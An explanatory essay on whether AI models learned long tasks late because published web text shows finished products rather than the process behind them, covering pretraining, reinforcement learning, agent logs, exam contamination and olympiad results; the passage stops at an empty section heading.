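# Finished Products and Missing Process: What Web Text Teaches AI About Long Tasks

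## The claim and what it assumes

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It gets most of its knowledge from an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web, including articles, textbooks, forum answers and computer code. People mostly publish such writing after they have finished the work behind it. A mathematics paper, for example, contains the proof but not the weeks of failed attempts before it.

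One explanation of how these models developed starts from that fact. They became good at exam questions, short essays and small programs early, and at projects lasting days much later. The proposed reason is that their training text contains many finished products (the published results of work, such as a paper, an essay or working code) but few process records (step-by-step accounts of how somebody did the work, including failures and corrections). Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Stream of Search (SoS)* that most training data "only reflects the outcome of a decision making process, not the process itself". Steve Newman had already made the case at greater length in the essay *Process vs. Product*, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model. He pointed out that GPT-4 had probably read the Sherlock Holmes stories, but nothing about how Conan Doyle devised the plots.

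The claim is about the order in which AI gained skills and the reasons for that order, not about what AI can't do now. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 the strongest models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, based on the latest measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI estimates that its AI systems succeeded without human help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March, on internal research jobs that would take a person two to four hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

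### How a model learns

Pretraining is the first stage. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model has to predict each token from the ones before it. The network starts out with random connection strengths, so if it receives "The capital of France is" it may well answer "toaster" (the example is Newman's). The training procedure compares this with the word that really came next and adjusts the connections, so that "Paris" becomes more likely and everything else less likely. It then repeats the step trillions of times on other passages. In symbols, for a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, training reduces

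$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually appeared.

The formula contains no term for whether the text is true or whether its writer went about the work sensibly, and it gives every token the same weight. Newman gives the example of a model that should produce "The capital of France is Paris". Adding "city" after "capital" and replacing "Paris" with "Rome" each change one word, so by a rough count they are equally bad. Newman also cites a Microsoft researcher's remark that reasoning comes up only once in every twenty or thirty words, which would mean that most of the corrections a model receives concern wording and style.

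Developers accept this because ordinary text is a free source of training questions with known answers. A long passage supplies thousands of them. Nobody has a comparable collection of a trillion steps in the writing of novels.

Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model makes its own attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, went through both kinds of training. It first learned from 30 million moves by human experts, until it could predict their moves 57% of the time, and then improved by playing against itself. For language models, developers build practice environments, which *Large language models are general but not that general* calls "gyms". In one of these, a model might use a simulated web browser over and over.

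Pretraining corrects a model at every word, while reinforcement learning may give it only a single score at the end of a practice task. Reinforcement learning is also much harder to apply when there is no clear or quick way to score the attempt. A program either passes its tests or fails them, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the choice of a new research direction as a case where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

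A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Instructions, documents and everything the model has written so far in the session must all fit inside it. Gandhi and colleagues limited their number puzzles to four starting numbers because a written-out search with five could run to 60,000 tokens, and their small model had a window of 4,096. Windows have grown since, but so have the tasks. A METR researcher's post, *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, mentions 16-hour tasks that take tens of millions of tokens.

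An agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command to run a program or open a file. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the context window, and the model reads it and picks the next action. This repeats until the task ends. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) contrasts agents, which may run by themselves for minutes or hours, with chatbot exchanges, which are often short and self-contained. The full sequence of reasoning, actions and results on one task is called a trajectory. It is a process record of the agent's own work, and people publish little that looks like one.

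### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Published text consists mostly of finished products.
2. Pretraining teaches a model to produce what its text shows.
3. Exam questions and similar short tasks look like that text. They are in distribution, meaning similar in kind, form and length to what the model trained on.
4. Long projects depend on trial and error, on backtracking (abandoning a line of attack and returning to an earlier point to try another) and on state-tracking (keeping an accurate account of what has been done, what has changed and what remains). Published text rarely shows any of these.
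5. So skill at exams comes early, and skill at long projects comes late.

"Rarely" is the right word in the fourth step. Gandhi and colleagues write in their abstract that models "rarely" see fruitful mistakes in training, but in their introduction they write that models "never" learn to search, plan or backtrack. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) notes that backtracking and self-correction are implicitly present in pretraining data, but less often than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The difference matters because if such material is scarce rather than absent, a bigger collection of text contains more of it, and later training has something to amplify.

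Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. At its plainest it is hard to dispute. Models that learn by next-token prediction "simply imitate the traces they see", according to *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), and if the traces contain a mistake followed by its repair, the model learns to make the mistake first. But a finished product also carries information about how it came to be. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes human writing on the web as a compressed form of the thinking behind it. The paper writes the text as $X$ and the latent thoughts, the unrecorded reasoning that led an author to write it, as $Z$, with

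$$p(Z, X) = p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z).$$

Ordinary pretraining data includes $X$ but usually not $Z$. Predicting $X$ very well might still require inferring something about $Z$, just as a reader who can guess the next line of a proof probably has some idea of what the mathematician was trying to do. The second premise must therefore mean that models are bad at inferring $Z$ from $X$, or at least that they were at the scale of the early 2020s.

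Newman's evidence on that point was long multiplication. A child learns a procedure and practices it, whereas a model's training data mostly contains results, such as 3523 × 5573 = 19,633,679, and the model would have to infer the procedure from them. GPT-4 got that product wrong in ten attempts out of ten. This is suggestive, but it is only one problem tested on one model, and the training data surely also included explanations of how to multiply. People can also make mistakes carrying out a procedure after reading a description of it.

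For the fourth premise, a project counts as long only if its parts depend on one another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. Newman gives a similar example from writing, in which a textbook author notices halfway through a chapter that the next concept depends on an idea planned for a later chapter. The right next step is to go back and change the outline, not to add another word to the chapter. The printed book shows only one word after another, in an order that looks planned from the start.

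Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires that no other part of training supplies what the text leaves out. This was approximately true for GPT-4, but it stopped being so soon afterwards. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) described a supply chain of companies selling AI developers practice environments meant to teach models skills such as using a browser or building a financial model in Excel.

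But practice is also biased toward short tasks. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* suggests that models do worse on long tasks probably because they have trained on fewer of them, since short tasks are easier to build and more of them fit in a fixed computing budget. That shortage would produce the same pattern, in which models succeed at exams earlier than at projects, even if the web were full of process records.

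### A strong and a weak version

The strong version of this argument is that a model that starts from web text cannot learn to carry out long projects. The weak version is that web text alone teaches this skill poorly, so the model has to learn it later from other data.

*Process vs. Product* has elements of both the strong and weak versions. Newman called language models a "side track" on the way to human-level intelligence, which sounds like the strong version. But the essay proposed training models on the process of doing complex work, by recording people or letting models practice, which is the weak version. Newman was pessimistic mainly about the expense, since each kind of task might need its own data.

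Newman also listed three ways the forecast could turn out wrong. Models might start learning from far fewer examples, as people do. They might absorb so many finished products that they could produce a textbook or a new algorithm straight off. Or they might become able to talk themselves through a complex problem step by step, perhaps with suitable training examples. Newman was "fairly skeptical" of this last route and thought it would still take training specific to each task. It is the closest of the three to how later reasoning models work.

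The two versions lead to different predictions about the length of tasks that AI can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the usual measure, the 50% time horizon. This is how long people typically take to do tasks that a given AI completes with a 50% success rate. The human time is a measure of difficulty, and the AI itself may need far less time.

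If the strong version is true, the time horizon should rise for as long as developers can stretch patterns from published text to cover slightly longer tasks, and then level off. More reinforcement learning should not raise it much. However, the strong version doesn't specify the task length at which this ceiling occurs. Models that began with web text now finish week-long tasks, which rules out a ceiling at an hour or a day, but a defender can always move it to a month or a year. This makes the claim hard to refute and not very informative.

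If the weak version is right, the time horizon should keep growing at a pace that depends on what developers add to the text. It should climb faster when they spend more on practice, and fastest in work where a computer can check the result and the model can try again thousands of times. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecasting post, gives roughly this account. It reports that growth became much faster after 2023, and it expects growth to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly.

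In a more pessimistic form of the weak version, the shortage gets worse as tasks get longer. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* argues that there will be less data for longer tasks, and that these tasks will require more fluid intelligence (the ability to work out something new), which models have less of than stored skill. Gains on METR's tasks would then overstate gains in real research. The post gives only about a 20% chance that this will seriously slow AI progress compared with one well-known set of forecasts.

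How much the weak version still matters depends on whether practice on short tasks carries over to long ones. Patel's later essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* says the leading developers are betting that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks will pick up a general ability to keep making progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. If they are right, the gap in published text explains a delay that is largely over. Otherwise, every extension of the time horizon will need longer practice tasks, which are slower to build and run. Patel calls the question open but leans toward doubt, partly because Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, remarked that a model trained on short contexts may get worse on long ones. Patel concedes that this may be reading too much into the remark.

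The weak version would also be in doubt if, after pretraining on ordinary web text and no further practice, the length of tasks models can finish grew as fast as their exam scores. Finding that task length grows faster in checkable work would support the weak version, but less decisively, because long tasks also tend to be vaguer and demand more judgment, and models might struggle with such tasks whatever text they had learned from.

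## What published text keeps and leaves out of the work behind it

Both versions of the argument assume that published text consists mostly of finished products. This assumption is more accurate for some kinds of text than for others.

### Articles, proofs and essays

In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, a talk from 1963, the biologist Medawar (1964) argued that the paper is a fraud because it gives a false picture of the thinking behind the work, not because anyone invented data. In a standard biology paper, the results section lists facts without comment, and the author discusses what they might mean only afterwards, as if he or she had started with an empty mind. Medawar, who admitted to exaggerating a little, objected that every experiment starts from an expectation, and that this expectation determines which observations count and which methods the scientist picks.

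Medawar did not object to the methods section, which records a procedure, though usually only the one that finally worked. A model trained on such articles therefore learns from text that omits the failed experiments and presents some hypotheses as if they came from the data when they actually came first. Medawar proposed moving the discussion to the beginning, which would put the successful hypothesis before the data but still leave out the rejected ones.

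In his Nobel lecture, *The Development of the Space-Time View of Quantum Electrodynamics*, the physicist Feynman (1965) said that scientists write articles so as "to cover all the tracks, to not worry about the blind alleys". He used the lecture to tell the personal story of his work because he knew of no dignified place to publish such an account.

Proofs are more compressed still. Take the textbook fact that $x^2$ comes within any positive distance $\varepsilon$ of 9 if $x$ is close enough to 3. A standard proof opens by announcing $\delta = \min(1, \varepsilon/7)$. If $x$ is within $\delta$ of 3, then $x + 3$ is less than 7, so

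$$|x^2 - 9| = |x-3|\,|x+3| < 7\delta \le \varepsilon.$$

Every step is correct, but the 7 seems to come from nowhere. The writer found it by starting from the last line, noticing that $x+3$ had to be bounded, and working back to a $\delta$ that would do. Readers can reconstruct this reasoning for a two-line proof, and many textbooks show the scratch work, but it is harder to reconstruct for a research paper. *Towards a database of motivated proofs*, a University of Cambridge abstract for a talk on a project by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, describes a literature full of definitions and lemmas that become useful only long after they appear. The abstract calls this a problem for people learning to do research and for AI systems that train on the literature.

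Published proofs preserve techniques. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, suggests that language models should be well suited to one standard way of building examples piece by piece, because their training data contains many instances of it. But proofs rarely preserve how somebody judged that one approach was worth another week and another wasn't. Gowers writes that models typically see only "tidied up proofs that hide the thought processes of their discoverers". He adds, however, that human mathematicians don't learn much about research from each other's experience either. They learn largely by doing it, so the gap in the literature can't be an absolute obstacle.

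The philosopher Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, had used the same example, contrasting the way a thinker finds a theorem with the way he presents it to the public. He called the first the context of discovery and the second the context of justification. The presentable version is a "rational reconstruction", which replaces the real steps of thought with ones that connect logically. Reichenbach considered it in a certain sense better than actual thinking, since people often understand what they think only once they have set it out. This favors finished products as training text, because they show how an argument ought to go. But Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach’s Contexts*, points out that Reichenbach allowed the reconstruction to contain logical errors, and that philosophers have since used his two terms in several incompatible ways.

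One of their disputes affects how useful the missing records would be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, many philosophers who adopted the distinction thought no rule could guide someone to a new idea. If so, even a complete diary of one discovery might contain little that helps with the next. In 1840, William Whewell agreed that there are no rules for having what he called a "happy thought". But he treated the thought as only the first part of a discovery. Afterwards the scientist goes back and forth, clarifying the idea, making the facts more exact and then testing the result, and Whewell believed this work did have methods. It probably takes up most of the time in a long project, so a record of it could be worth learning from even if inspiration can't be taught.

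An essay's drafts and deleted paragraphs usually disappear, but some writers keep a tidied version of their search for an answer in the text. In his post, for example, Gowers tries out the theory that language models are particularly good at finding counterexamples, has trouble saying what counts as a counterexample, and settles on a different explanation. At the end he says he hadn't been sure where the post would go.

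Question-and-answer pages keep more of what went wrong. A programmer asking for help will often post the error message and the fixes that failed, so that other people don't suggest them again. Comments under a wrong answer may explain what is wrong with it. But the accepted answer tends to be a few lines of working code, without the experiments that led to them. These exchanges are also short, so they can show a mistake and its repair but seldom how a decision caused a problem days later.

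### Code and pull requests

A code repository holds a project's files and usually their history. The history is a series of commits, which are saved sets of changes, each with a short message. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Commit*, compare the current files to a finished building, where a visitor can't tell why the builders put in a particular support.

They also tested whether the history contains anything useful that the current files lack. An agent attempted 24 past changes to one repository without seeing the real solutions, compared each attempt with what the human experts had done, and wrote down lessons for itself. It then attempted seven later changes. In the best of four setups, the files it edited overlapped 80% with those the experts had edited, compared with 61% without the lessons. In another setup, the lessons did not change the overlap. Seven tasks from one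 repository are weak evidence, and the benefit may have come from seeing accepted solutions rather than how the project grew.

Even a full commit history leaves out what happened between commits, including the commands the programmer ran, the tests that failed and the edits the programmer undid a minute later. A pull request, which is a proposed code change that other developers can review before it joins the project, adds a description and sometimes an argument about the change, but it still leaves out those steps.

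Researchers can now compare an AI agent's work with the published result. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, collected the logs of agents that run on GitHub, a widely used site for sharing code, and linked them to the resulting pull requests. The data cover 635,886 sessions in 40,565 public repositories from May 2025 to September 2026. A session is one run of an agent, and failed runs are included. The logs contain 75,631,136 entries, or about 119 per session. An entry may be a user's message, the result of an action, or the agent's own output, such as its reasoning. Sessions with non-empty logs average 45.6 tool calls. About 40% of all calls view, search or edit files, and another 37% run commands.

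One of the tasks comes from the repository of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. In the first session, the agent made a fix that a reviewer had asked for. The fix led to merge conflicts, where two sets of changes clash and somebody has to choose between them, and a second session dealt with these. A reader of the pull request can see the changed lines, the description and the discussion. The reader needs the log to find out which files an agent read before editing, whether it ran the tests, and how it reacted to any test failures.

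The logs take up 63.0 of the dataset's 64.9 gigabytes. That share exaggerates how much a pull request omits, because the dataset excludes the commits themselves and the logs probably repeat a lot of text each time an agent opens a file. Still, an ordinary pull request leaves out dozens of actions.

The log records an agent's steps, not a person's. It starts after a developer has decided what to ask for, so it doesn't cover how the developer noticed the problem or why it seemed worth fixing. A list of actions can also leave out the reasons for them. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined 557 sessions from a smaller collection called SWE-chat. They had planned to classify why agents looked at each document, but dropped the idea because tool-call logs don't show the reason. They did count how often agents consulted documentation (1,615 times)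 and how often they wrote or edited it (1,401 times). A pull request can include what an agent wrote, but doesn't list the documents it read.

### Why people leave the process out

Keeping a record takes effort, and few people want to read one. SWE-chat covers 707 repositories, all from developers who installed a logging tool and chose to save its output with their code. GitHub's platform keeps logs automatically, so Richards and colleagues could cover more than fifty times as many repositories. Some of that difference may be because few developers had heard of the tool.

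Privacy matters too, because a log of real work can contain passwords, customers' data or remarks about colleagues. Richards and colleagues describe a dataset of 4,265 conversations with coding agents. Its creators removed the prompts, tool inputs and agents' output before releasing it. Microsoft researchers studied 13.5 million conversations and published only aggregate figures.

Embarrassment is another reason writers leave out the process. Medawar thought many scientists were ashamed to admit that their hypotheses come from guesswork and inspiration. The science writer Ball, in *Why science needs to talk about failure*, blames a research culture that rewards only success.

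Concern about credit can also lead researchers to keep unfinished work private. Gowers, in *Creating a database of motivated proofs*, explains that he held back from open collaboration partly because his doctoral students needed work they could call their own. He had earlier been less worried about rivals. Inverse's *Dream Teams* quotes him as saying that open collaboration carries little danger of being scooped, because everyone can see where the ideas came from. In September 2026, however, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that a mere rumor of someone working on a problem can now set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it first, and that researchers may therefore stop sharing promising directions (quoted in Willison, 2026). If Tao is right, public records of mathematics in progress could become rarer at a time when AI developers want more of them.

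Some of the process is never written down because nobody can put it into words. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives the example of cyclists, who keep their balance without being able to explain how and may have an entirely wrong theory about it. *The tacit dimension* (Polanyi, 1966) begins its argument with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". This also applies to intellectual work. Medical students read about symptoms in textbooks but learn to recognize them at the bedside, and a specialist who classifies insects needs years of practice with specimens.

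Polanyi's explanation is that a skilled person relies on many small cues while attending to something else. A batsman watches the ball, and misses it if he looks at the bat. Polanyi also cites experiments in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which they were. So if experts are asked to fill the gap by writing down how they work, some of what they write may be false. Watching them is better, because, as Polanyi accepted, studies of a person's movements can identify parts of a skill that the person couldn't describe. But he thought the learner would still have to discover how to combine those parts.

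### Records that do show the work

The best-known counterexample is Polymath, an experiment in open mathematics that Gowers began on his blog in early 2009. The goal was an elementary proof for a special case of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which already had a long and difficult proof. Roughly, the theorem is that in a noughts-and-crosses board with enough dimensions, anyone who fills a fixed share of the cells must complete a line, however small the share. According to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2009), a university mathematician and an Arizona high school teacher were among the first to reply, and the record eventually ran to 800 substantive comments and 170,000 words by more than two dozen people. They had a proof in about six weeks.

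The comments, including the wrong turns, are still available to read. In Scientific American's *Project Polymath*, Gowers suggests that perhaps nobody had ever before recorded the whole route to solving a serious problem in mathematical research. If he is right, the project shows that published text can preserve the process, but also that it rarely has in the long history of mathematics. Even this record is incomplete. The same article observes that mathematicians at a blackboard also communicate by voice and gesture, and Barany, in *‘[B]ut this is blog maths and we’re free to make up conventions*, a study of the project, found many features of the work that nobody could recover even from the full blog.

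Less famous records are far more common. On the mailing list for the Linux operating system, programmers post several versions of a change and reviewers say what is wrong with each. Issue threads, the discussions attached to a repository's bug reports, often contain wrong guesses about the cause before somebody finds it. Wikipedia keeps every saved version of every article and the arguments on its discussion pages. A few scientists publish their laboratory notebooks as they go, including failed experiments.

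Each of these records has gaps. A Wikipedia history shows that an editor deleted a paragraph, but it doesn't always show why, and it doesn't show what the editor read beforehand. Programmers post to a mailing list once they have something fit to show, so their earlier work is missing. Still, these records contain corrections and reversals spread over weeks or months, which finished articles rarely do.

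Coding agents have begun to leave working notes, such as plans, brainstorms and records of checks. About a quarter of the documentation activity that Gao and Chen counted involved these notes. Anyone can read them when developers save the files in a public repository.

### What reaches a training collection

Public material may never reach a model. Developers usually start from the output of a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Wikipedia asks crawlers not to visit the pages that hold old versions of its articles, though it offers the full history as a separate download. GitHub's web pages show only an abridged form of each session log in the AgentLogs material, so Richards and colleagues had to request the full logs through a partly undocumented interface meant for software. A crawler that saved the ordinary pages would have missed much of the process.

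The next step is deduplication, which removes near-copies so that a model doesn't read the same text over and over. A common method breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words and compares the two sets of runs, $A$ and $B$, by their overlap

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose an editor changes 20 scattered words in a 2,000-word article. Each version has 1,996 five-word runs, and each changed word affects five of them. The versions share about 1,896 runs out of 2,096 different ones, so $J$ is about 0.90. With a cutoff of 0.8, the program treats them as duplicates and throws one away. This is sensible for two copies of a news story, but in an edit history it removes the comparison that would show a model how somebody improved the text.

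Quality filters can remove even more of the process. Many favor prose that resembles reference works or textbooks, unlike a thread full of error messages and abandoned guesses. Even people who want process records filter them heavily. Li and colleagues began with 2,738 commits and kept 386, about one in seven, after dropping trivial changes, such as those with fewer than ten modified lines, and using a language model to select instructive commits. That was reasonable for their experiment, but a fix for a mistake made the day before is often only a line or two long, so a ten-line minimum would exclude it.

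The text about process that does get through is also a small share of the training data. The whole Polymath discussion is perhaps a quarter of a million tokens, while training collections contain trillions. Developers can recover part of the loss by deliberately gathering commits and issue threads, as some builders of code models have done, and by training on agents' logs. Most laboratory and office work has no comparable public archive.

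## Why exam questions resemble the training text

The argument's third premise is that exam questions are in distribution, which could mean three things. The training data might contain the exact exam question. It might contain other questions of the same type, such as old bar exam questions about contracts. Or exam questions might resemble the data only in form, because the data is full of short, self-contained problems that have one agreed answer and appear near worked solutions to similar problems.

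The meaning of a high score depends on how closely the exam matches the training text. If the training text included the question, the model may remember the answer. If it included many questions of that type, the model may have learned a technique that is of little use outside the exam. If only the form is familiar, the model has to work out the content, which takes more general skill.

### GPT-4's exam results

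OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) listed GPT-4's scores on dozens of exams written for people. The model scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. OpenAI put this at around the 90th percentile, compared with the 10th for its previous model, GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also reached about the 88th percentile on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools.

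OpenAI did no training aimed at these exams, but a minority of the questions had appeared in the training data. It scored each exam with and without those questions and reported the lower result. It also found that multiple-choice scores were about the same on average before and after the later training on human feedback, so the skill came mainly from pretraining.

The bar exam percentile soon came into dispute. The organization that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the 90th percentile matched a chart from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score lower. A July chart put GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile. Martínez estimated that it was at the 62nd percentile among people taking the exam for the first time, and at about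 the 48th among those who passed. The researchers who ran the original test reject this conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the researchers had graded the essays. Even with the original grades, GPT-4 scored at the 86th percentile of July test takers on multiple choice and only the 48th on essays. That gap fits the idea that GPT-4 did best where each question had one agreed answer.

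But some of GPT-4's worst results were also on questions with one agreed answer. On the AMC 10, a multiple-choice mathematics contest for high-school students, it scored 30 out of 150, or 36 without image input. Random guessing scores 30 on average, and a blank paper gets 37.5 because the contest gives some credit for unanswered questions. Past AMC papers and their solutions are widely available on the web, so a familiar form and type of question were not enough for a good score.

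### Exams written after the training data

Researchers can check whether a model has memorized questions by giving it an exam written after its training data ended. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, cites a study in which some older models, GPT-4o and several from DeepSeek, did much worse on LeetCode coding problems that came out after the models' release or cutoff dates.

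Newer models mostly don't show such a drop. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent decline on recent editions of Poland's medical and dental exams. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions whose sources were newer than their training data. But there were very few such questions for the newest models, and only three for GPT-5.4.

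The results on new mathematics exams are clearer. On the 2025 USA Math Olympiad, where students write full proofs, the best model released before the exam scored just under 5%. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 exam. In July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced the first perfect AI scores under official judging at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* notes that companies received the problems only after the contestants took the exam. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested five models on the same six problems, and Claude Fable 5 solved them all.

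A published training cutoff doesn't guarantee that a model has never seen later exam questions. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) points out that the date usually describes the pretraining data, and that developers may use newer material in later training. The paper's model had a cutoff of January 2025, but Google released it in February 2026, seven months after the physics olympiad used to test it.

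An exam held after the model's release, such as the University of Tokyo's 2026 entrance exam, avoids this problem. ChatGPT scored 503 out of 550 on the science papers, 50 points above the best human applicant, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026). It got full marks in mathematics, up from 38 out of 120 in the previous year's test. The company that ran the test used GPT-5.2 Thinking, according to Inquirer's *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams*, and OpenAI had released that model before the exam.

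Although memorized questions can't explain the scores of current models, familiar types of question might, because a new exam usually tests old techniques. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched part of the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that set the same task as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of problems in a test set from the programming contest site CodeForces.

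Ordinary checks miss nearly all of these reworded items. OpenAI's method for GPT-4, which looks for matching runs of 50 characters, would have caught 6.5% of those for CodeForces and 0.3% of those for MBPP. The "minority" of exam questions that OpenAI found therefore probably included only near-exact copies, and GPT-4's training text may have contained many more in reworded form.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested how far the benefit of such items spreads. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test based on short stories such as murder mysteries. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half, and by just as much on the half the model had never seen in any form. It did not rise on TrueDetective, a different set of mystery puzzles. The model seems to have done more than memorize answers, but to have learned to handle only one type of question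 rather than mysteries in general. The evidence that the benefit stops there is weaker than the evidence for the gain on MuSR, because Olmo 3 did little better than guessing on TrueDetective and a small improvement might not have shown up.

### The search behind a printed solution

None of this explains why GPT-4 did so badly on a contest with so many published solutions. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, offer a reason. A textbook solution to an easy algebra problem shows how to find the answer, and a student who follows the same steps on a similar problem will get there. A textbook solution to a hard problem usually leaves out the search that produced it. They write the real process as

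$$q \to z_1 \to \dots \to z_K \to (s_1, \dots, s_n, a),$$

where $q$ is the question, the $z$'s are the latent thoughts, the $s$'s are the printed steps and $a$ is the answer. A written-out series of steps is known as a chain of thought, so they call the hidden part the Meta Chain-of-Thought. For an easy problem there are few $z$'s, or none that matter. For a hard one, a model trained on the printed text has to go straight from $q$ to $s_1$, although the author could only write $s_1$ after finding the whole solution.

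One example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 IMO. A finite set of points lies in a plane, with no three on a line. A line through one of the points turns clockwise around it until it hits another point, which becomes the new pivot, and this process repeats forever. Can one choose the starting point and line so that every point serves as a pivot infinitely many times?

The answer is yes, and the proof is short. Suppose there are $2k+1$ points (an even number needs only a small change).

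1. Start with a line through one point that has $k$ points on each side.
2. When the line hits a new point, the old pivot ends up on the side that the new one came from. The line therefore still has $k$ points on each side after every change of pivot.
3. Take any point $Q$. Some line through $Q$ also has $k$ points on each side, because turning a line halfway around $Q$ swaps the two sides, and the count on each side changes by one at a time.
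4. Within half a turn, the windmill's line becomes parallel to that line through $Q$. Two different parallel lines can't both divide the points equally, so they must be the same line, and $Q$ is the pivot. This happens again in every half turn.

The proof needs no advanced mathematics, but very few contestants found it. According to Xiang and colleagues, most tried arguments about the convex hull (the outline formed by the outermost points) or about paths through networks, without success. The successful contestants experimented with drawings until they saw a pattern. Step 1 looks arbitrary until the reader reaches step 4, much like the 7 in the proof about $x^2$. The solution is widely available online, but explanations of why the popular approaches fail are scarce. Xiang and colleagues don't cite any contestants' notes, so their account of the failed attempts is hard to check.

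Xiang and colleagues also compare the lengths of solutions to competition problems at several levels of difficulty. Most models' solutions were about as long as the published human ones. OpenAI's o1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering, wrote about as much as people did on the easiest problems and far more on harder ones. Its lead in accuracy also generally grew with difficulty. This is what one would expect if the other models were imitating published solutions while o1 carried out the search that those solutions leave out. It doesn't prove that the lack of search held the other models back, since o1 differed from them in other ways too. Xiang and colleagues also accept that a model can do some of the search without writing it out.

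The search can be large. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the chip company NVIDIA that earned 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, just above the cutoff for a gold medal. For each problem, the system began with 384 attempts at a proof and judged each one 16 times. If no attempt passed all 16 judgments, it revised the most promising ones and judged them again, for up to eight rounds.

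The system had generated about 707 million tokens by the time it had all six proofs it submitted. If a proof is around 2,000 tokens long (a rough guess), that is about 60,000 tokens of work for every token submitted. A person would need far fewer, since much of this work was repeated checking and parallel attempts at the same thing. Someone who read only the six proofs would see none of it. The proof submitted for Problem 6 earned one point out of seven. The team let the search run past the deadline, and after another 610 million tokens it produced a proof that independent mathematicians gave four points.

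### One scale for exams and projects

The third premise is therefore true of some exams and only partly true of others. The printed solution to a difficult olympiad question is a finished product, just as a research paper is. It is more useful to compare exams and projects by how much unrecorded work went into each recorded output, which places them on a single scale.

A well-read person can answer some questions at once, with an explanation that contains nearly all the reasoning. IMO problems take much longer. Contestants have four and a half hours for three of them, yet a solution may fit on a page. Research can take longer still. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* compares the nine hours of the IMO with the nine years that a problem at the frontier of mathematics can take.

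GPT-4's results on LeetCode are consistent with this explanation. It solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. All of these had the same form and came from the same site, but the harder ones generally take more trial and error. Another possible explanation is that the easier problems were more likely to have a reworded version in the training data, as Spiesberger and colleagues found for CodeForces.

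The scale doesn't measure length. Translating a long novel takes months, but the original and the translation together show most of what the translator did, sentence by sentence. Models should therefore learn to translate novels well before they can solve the windmill problem, even though its solution is only a paragraph long.

A problem's place on the scale also depends on what the solver has already read. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one of the problems, number 397, had been a question on China's 2012 test for choosing its IMO team. A solver who remembered the solution from that test would have needed almost none of the searching that the problem otherwise required.

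The hidden work behind an exam answer also differs in kind from the hidden work in a long project. An olympiad contestant can fit it on a few sheets of scratch paper and throw away a failed attempt without losing much work. In a project lasting months, it includes hundreds of small decisions that later work relies on, and a mistake in one of them may go unnoticed until much of the project depends on it.

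## How mistakes build up over many steps

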